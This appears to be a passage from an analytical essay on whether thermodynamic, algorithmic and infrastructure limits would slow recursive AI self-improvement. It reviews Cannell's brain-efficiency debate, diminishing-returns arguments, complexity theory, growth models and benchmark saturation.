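The software figure looks too high as an estimate of the room left today. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, a thousandth of what Forethought assumed. This training figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, commenting there, points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

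With 10²⁶ in place of 10²⁹, the gap between a model and a human learner shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two. The range becomes 6 to 14 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 10. This assumes the Claude models are roughly as capable as the GPT-6 that Forethought had in mind, which is hard to check. If they are, AI starts a thousand times closer to the same ceiling, but software could still raise effective compute about ten billionfold.

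Most of that remaining room comes from Forethought's estimate that software could outperform the brain by 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 100 million. Unlike the chip estimate, which relies on Landauer's principle, the software estimate has no calculation from physics to support it.

### Cannell's objection

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* challenges the premise that the brain is far from the limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had put the brain about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit, close to the factor of 600,000 in the table. Cannell puts it within about one order of magnitude of that limit. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after machines match the brain, and an intelligence explosion could make that progress happen much faster. Matching the brain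 will use up most of the available improvement if Cannell is right, and progress after that will be slower.

Cannell's argument has three parts. First, a reliable bit needs much more energy than Landauer's minimum. That minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, but a switch using so little energy gives the wrong result almost half the time. Cannell estimates that a reliable one needs about 1 electronvolt. Second, he treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use that much energy to pass a bit along. On this model, the brain's wiring needs 0.1 to 1 watt. Third, he takes synapses to be analogue devices that multiply with roughly 8-bit precision, which requires about 100,000 charged particles per multiplication and adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, which leaves little room for greater energy efficiency.

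DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, answers each part of Cannell's argument. Representing a bit reliably does take more than kT ln 2 of energy, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with analogue parts. DaemonicSigil puts the thermodynamic minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication below 0.32 electronvolts, against about 6,000 on Cannell's analysis.

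Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which do not recover the energy in their bits, and agreed he should have said so more carefully. This concedes a lot, because his limit then depends on what engineers can build. He thinks reversible computers may never be practical and points out that hardly anyone works on them.

Critics also challenged the wire model as a description of conventional hardware. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports the results of a contest to find errors in Cannell's post. A contestant called spxtr calculated from the specifications of a real coaxial cable that it should lose about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, against Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10. Steven Byrnes, another winner, argued that Landauer's principle does not apply to wires as short as those in a chip, because the voltage rises everywhere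 on the wire at once. Neighbouring tiles therefore never hold different bits, and copying a bit from one to the next erases nothing. The organiser, who had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He described himself as a layman on the technical questions, but the cable is strong evidence, since one working example is enough to refute a supposed minimum.

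Other critics doubted that the brain's efficiency matters much. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains to birds, which fly very efficiently. Aeroplanes use far more energy but fly faster, which is practical because fuel is cheap. Another commenter, on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, argued that a machine with a brain's abilities could use a thousand times as much power as a brain without its electricity bill making much difference.

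Cannell answers that more power would let more minds run but would not make them faster. A single graphics chip of 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory it needed. About 1,000 chips could hold the network, and together they would run 1,000 copies of it, each at about human speed. Adding more chips would add more copies. Cannell concludes that no superintelligence on conventional hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware.

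Even if no machine ever became more efficient than the brain, the number of copies could be enormous. The 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 would power 47 million brains at 20 watts each. Cannell himself expects the world's electricity supply could eventually support up to a trillion brain-sized agents.

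## Whether nearer obstacles stop self-improvement first

The exact physical limits of computation matter only if self-improving systems can get near them and if the extra computation makes those systems more intelligent. People who accept the same limits still disagree about both conditions.

### What more computation buys

Suppose a computer searches for the right series of yes-or-no choices by testing every possible series, one per operation. Each extra choice doubles the number of series to test. A computer running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, a middling estimate of the brain's speed, can test every series of about 50 choices in a second. The ultimate laptop, at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, can do this for about 169 choices, only 119 more.

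Özkural's *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) found a similar limit on learning. A brute-force learner looks for the shortest program that accounts for its data, and each extra bit of program length doubles the search. Lloyd estimated that the universe has performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations. A learner that used all of them could be sure of finding only programs of up to about 400 bits.

Özkural concluded that learning has to be incremental, with new ideas built on old ones. Finding 400 bits at once takes about 10¹²⁰ attempts, but finding them in ten stages of 40 bits takes about 10¹³, which a machine as fast as a brain could make in a hundredth of a second. Searching in stages works only if the learner can tell at each stage whether it has found the right 40 bits.

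So brute force is a poor guide to what computation is worth. Since Yampolskiy defines intelligence as beating brute force, the 119 choices show what hardware can do with no intelligence at all. Better algorithms get far more from the same hardware:

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest n in one second at 10¹⁵ per second | Largest n at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2ⁿ (brute force) | 50 | 169 |
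| n³ | 100,000 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| n² | 32 million | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which the same minds run faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which the minds become more intelligent. If a simulated society and everything around it ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice no change and would be no more intelligent. They would gain an advantage only relative to a world that stayed slow, because they would have more time to think between events in that world.

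Walsh makes the same point with a dog, which would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that IQ tests are timed, so a faster thinker would score higher. He adds that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, though he admits this is speculation. He also compares the dog to an Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if sped up. This comparison gives his argument little support, since the faster processor would succeed only because somebody had already written the speech recognition program.

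The writer Ramez Naam used diminishing returns to argue against an intelligence explosion. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is about 70% of 2. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself and get a successor just as intelligent.

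Naam's calculation also leaves out what the team has already done. If a team with an intelligence of 1 built an AI with an intelligence of 2, the team overcame a difficulty of 4. An AI twice as able should overcome a difficulty of 8 in the same time, and so build a successor with an intelligence of 2.8. Later generations gain less and less, and intelligence levels off at 4. But if every generation had ten times as much time or hardware, it would level off at 40. Returns diminish in Naam's model, but the stopping point depends on resources that he held fixed.

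More broadly, Branwen replies that complexity theory mostly describes how hard it is to solve the worst cases exactly, which practical work seldom requires. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is intractable in the worst case, but programs have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the best possible.

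He adds that small advantages add up. By his figures, the best chess program of 2016 would be expected to score 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Animals show something similar. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. A cat doesn't seem ten times as clever as a mouse, so each added neuron probably brings less than the one before, but the step from cat to person still changed the planet. (Brains differ in more than size, of course.)

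This refutes the claim that complexity theory makes superintelligence impossible, but it doesn't show that returns to computation are high. To measure those returns, researchers would have to hold the software constant, vary the computation over many orders of magnitude, and see how many hard, open-ended problems the system could solve at each level.

### Diminishing returns

Walsh also argues that a system could improve itself forever and still make only limited gains. If the first improvement adds 50% to its intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total approaches but never exceeds twice the starting level.

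Yampolskiy answers that shrinking steps can still add up to infinity. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which eventually exceeds any number. But it grows slowly. If the first term is the system's starting intelligence, reaching ten times that level takes 12,367 terms, and reaching a hundred times takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³. A system that had made one such improvement every second since the Big Bang would now be about 41 times as intelligent as when it began.

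Whether the series has a limit matters very little. Suppose the first improvement doubles the system's intelligence, and each later one is 99% as large as the one before. The total is bounded, as in Walsh's example, but the bound is about 100 times the starting level, and the system gets most of the way there within a few hundred steps. The harmonic series is unbounded, but it grows far less than this in any realistic time.

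Yampolskiy's other, more promising answer is that an improving system may also get better at finding improvements, which would offset the growing difficulty of finding them. He says it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish, but offers no evidence for those odds. The useful evidence would be the size of successive gains per unit of research effort, excluding what extra people and chips contributed.

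### Limits in software

In the "Seed AI" paper, Yampolskiy wrote that limits in software "may present even bigger obstacles" than limits in hardware. Some problems, such as checkers, already have a perfect solution, and others have no general solution. The best-known of the latter is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop.

Yampolskiy's argument about the problems in between assumes that P and NP differ. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose answers a computer can check that quickly, even if finding them takes much longer. If they do differ, he argues, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and better solutions will come from more hardware, "not higher intelligence."

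Whether P and NP differ is still unknown. Even if they do, the conclusion about intelligence doesn't follow, because a more intelligent system could still find better approximations or recognize that the cases it needs to solve are easy. Scott Aaronson, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, adds that any such limit would apply to human brains too. To outdo people, machines would need only better rules of thumb than evolution gave us. By 2017 Yampolskiy agreed that a system can be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

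A related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has already failed. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which n yes-or-no variables must satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis held that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that one of its models had found the central algorithm with no human input.

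The exponent can now grow more slowly than n. To see what that could be worth, imagine an algorithm that took 2 to the power of √n steps. In one second, a machine as fast as a brain could solve problems with about 2,500 variables instead of 50. (This is only an illustration. An algorithm can be faster in theory and still too slow at any size people care about.)

An AI removed a limit that many people had presumed software would always face. No new algorithm could raise the speed of light. But some software limits are also firm, such as the halting problem, which has been proved unsolvable. Apparent physical limits can also turn out to be wrong. Jordan's low-energy computer overturned a common inference about energy and speed without breaking any law of physics. Yampolskiy's software ceiling is shaky because it rests on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. A proof would make the ceiling firmer, though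 it still wouldn't be low, and a practical fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem would remove it.

Testing is a more immediate obstacle. Yampolskiy asks how a system could compare two versions of itself if one were better at chess and the other at poker, or measure an intelligence greater than its own. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, found the same difficulty throughout their survey of 1,250 papers. Systems improve themselves most where something reliable, such as a proof checker, verifies the results, and least where they judge their own work. In one study they describe, language models revised their own literary translations, and style improved more than accuracy.

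For some problems, a checker completely removes the difficulty of testing results. A simple program can verify a proof that it could never have found, however intelligent the system that produced it. Most decisions about which research to pursue have no such checker. If AI systems began to improve steadily at tasks without a checker, and without people judging the results, that would be good evidence that testing is not a lasting barrier.

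### Power, heat and construction

Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when self-improvement could run to infinity in a finite time. They write capability as I and let it grow at the rate

dI/dt = aIᵖ,

where a sets the pace and p describes how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. If p is greater than 1, I becomes infinite at the time I₀^(1−p)/(a(p−1)), where I₀ is the starting capability. With I₀ = 1, p = 2 and a = 0.1 per year, that happens after ten years. If p is exactly 1, capability doubles about every seven years forever and is never infinite.

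They then add physical limits, which cap the rate of improvement at Φ(I) × φ. Φ describes the feedback from capability, I, and φ is the lowest of three ceilings. One comes from power and cooling, through Landauer's principle, and the other two come from how fast data can move in and out of the machine and its memory. If φ stays finite and Φ grows at most in proportion to I, capability can't become infinite in finite time.

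The theorem rules out very little. A data centre with a fixed power supply whose AI doubled in capability every month would satisfy it, and the AI would be a million times more capable in 20 months. If the feedback were stronger than proportional, the theorem wouldn't apply, and the equations would allow infinite capability inside one building. The power limit therefore prevents infinite capability only if the software feedback is no stronger than proportional. Anbar Jafari and colleagues propose ways of estimating p but fit no data, so this assumption remains untested. Their recommended measure of capability also couldn't become infinite under any conditions, because it tracks how far errors on a set of benchmarks have fallen towards the lowest possible level.

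How much would a finite ceiling slow growth along the way? The simplest capped growth curve is

dC/dt = gC(1 − C/K),

where C is effective compute, K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate far below it. Growth slows by the fraction C/K. With a ceiling a million times above the starting point, a system that has already grown a thousandfold is growing only 0.1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. It reaches half the ceiling, where growth has slowed by half, after about as many doublings as the whole distance contains:

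| Distance to the ceiling | Doublings | Time at one doubling every six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 20 | 10 years |
| 13 orders of magnitude | 43 | 22 years |
| 33 orders of magnitude | 110 | 55 years |

These distances match Forethought's estimates of the room for improvement in chips up to Landauer's limit, in software, and in everything combined if the Sun's full output were used. Even with the nearest limit, nearly all the slowing comes in the last few doublings.

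The curve assumes that improvements get no harder until the ceiling is close. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, assumes that they get harder all the way. He measures capability, x, on a logarithmic scale, by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks, and writes its growth as

dx/dt = r f(x) e^Φ.

Here r is the basic pace of research, f(x) shrinks as the easier discoveries run out, and e^Φ is the boost from AI's help, which arrives after a delay. (This Φ is not the one in the 2025 model.) In his main scenarios f(x) = (1 − x/X)², where X is the frontier. Halfway to the frontier, research without AI's help has slowed to a quarter of its original pace. On the capped curve, growth has slowed by 0.1% after covering three of the six orders of magnitude to the ceiling.

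Each improvement leads to a larger one if the ratio χa/σ is above 1, and the effect dies away if it is below 1. Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. As progress nears a fixed frontier, σ grows without limit, so the ratio must eventually fall below 1. But a new research paradigm could move the frontier and start the process again.

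Burtsev put human-level AI halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80% of the way, and set the pace without AI's help so that human-level AI arrives in 24 years. Then he varied only the gain:

| Gain, a | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
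| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The frontier is in the same place in every row, but the last step takes from less than six months to 72 years. Burtsev chose the gains to show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured them, so these times are not forecasts.

He also considers power stations and data centres, which take years to build. For illustration, he supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much effective compute as human-level AI and that the available supply grows by about 28% a year. In the scenario with a gain of 3, infrastructure causes no delay if the supply is eight times what human-level AI needs when the software for human-level AI is ready. If the supply is only twice what is needed, superintelligence is delayed by about four years, according to his equations.

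Construction becomes a greater constraint when software improves faster. With a gain of 15, the software is ready for superintelligence less than six months after human-level AI. Starting from the same eightfold surplus, the supply of compute would need about ten years to catch up, or a little over two years if it tripled annually. A hundredfold increase in compute is tiny compared with what physics allows, so on these assumptions a shortage of buildings and electricity would limit the system long before any physical limit on computing did.

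The need to build more hardware may not stop self-improvement first, because better software might reduce the compute that superintelligence needs, or AI might speed up construction. The relevant measures are how much each generation of AI shortens the work of building the next, and how often finished software has to wait for hardware.

### Whether the ceiling is already close

Arle argued in 2025 that AI's benchmark results are already approaching the ceiling. If that were right, the physical limits of computation would not matter, because AI would reach the limit of intelligence first.

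Scores flatten near the top of any test with a maximum score, so the flattening is little evidence that the ability being tested has stopped improving. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The score can now rise by at most 2.4 percentage points, even if the ability improves by much more.

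Unsolved problems are a better test because they have no maximum score. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the preceding six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. This increase is hard to reconcile with a ceiling near the human level, at least in mathematics.

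AI's success in mathematics may overstate its general ability, though, because mathematical results are unusually easy to check. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude models were writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, while choosing which problems matter remained a bottleneck. People already choose problems well, so AI's weakness at it can't be a universal limit on intelligence, but it could delay self-improvement for a long time.

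A plateau above the human level would be stronger evidence for a nearby ceiling if it occurred on tasks with no maximum score and persisted when researchers added computation and changed the algorithms. It would also have to appear in several unrelated fields, since a single plateau could just mean that one problem has a perfect solution, as checkers does.
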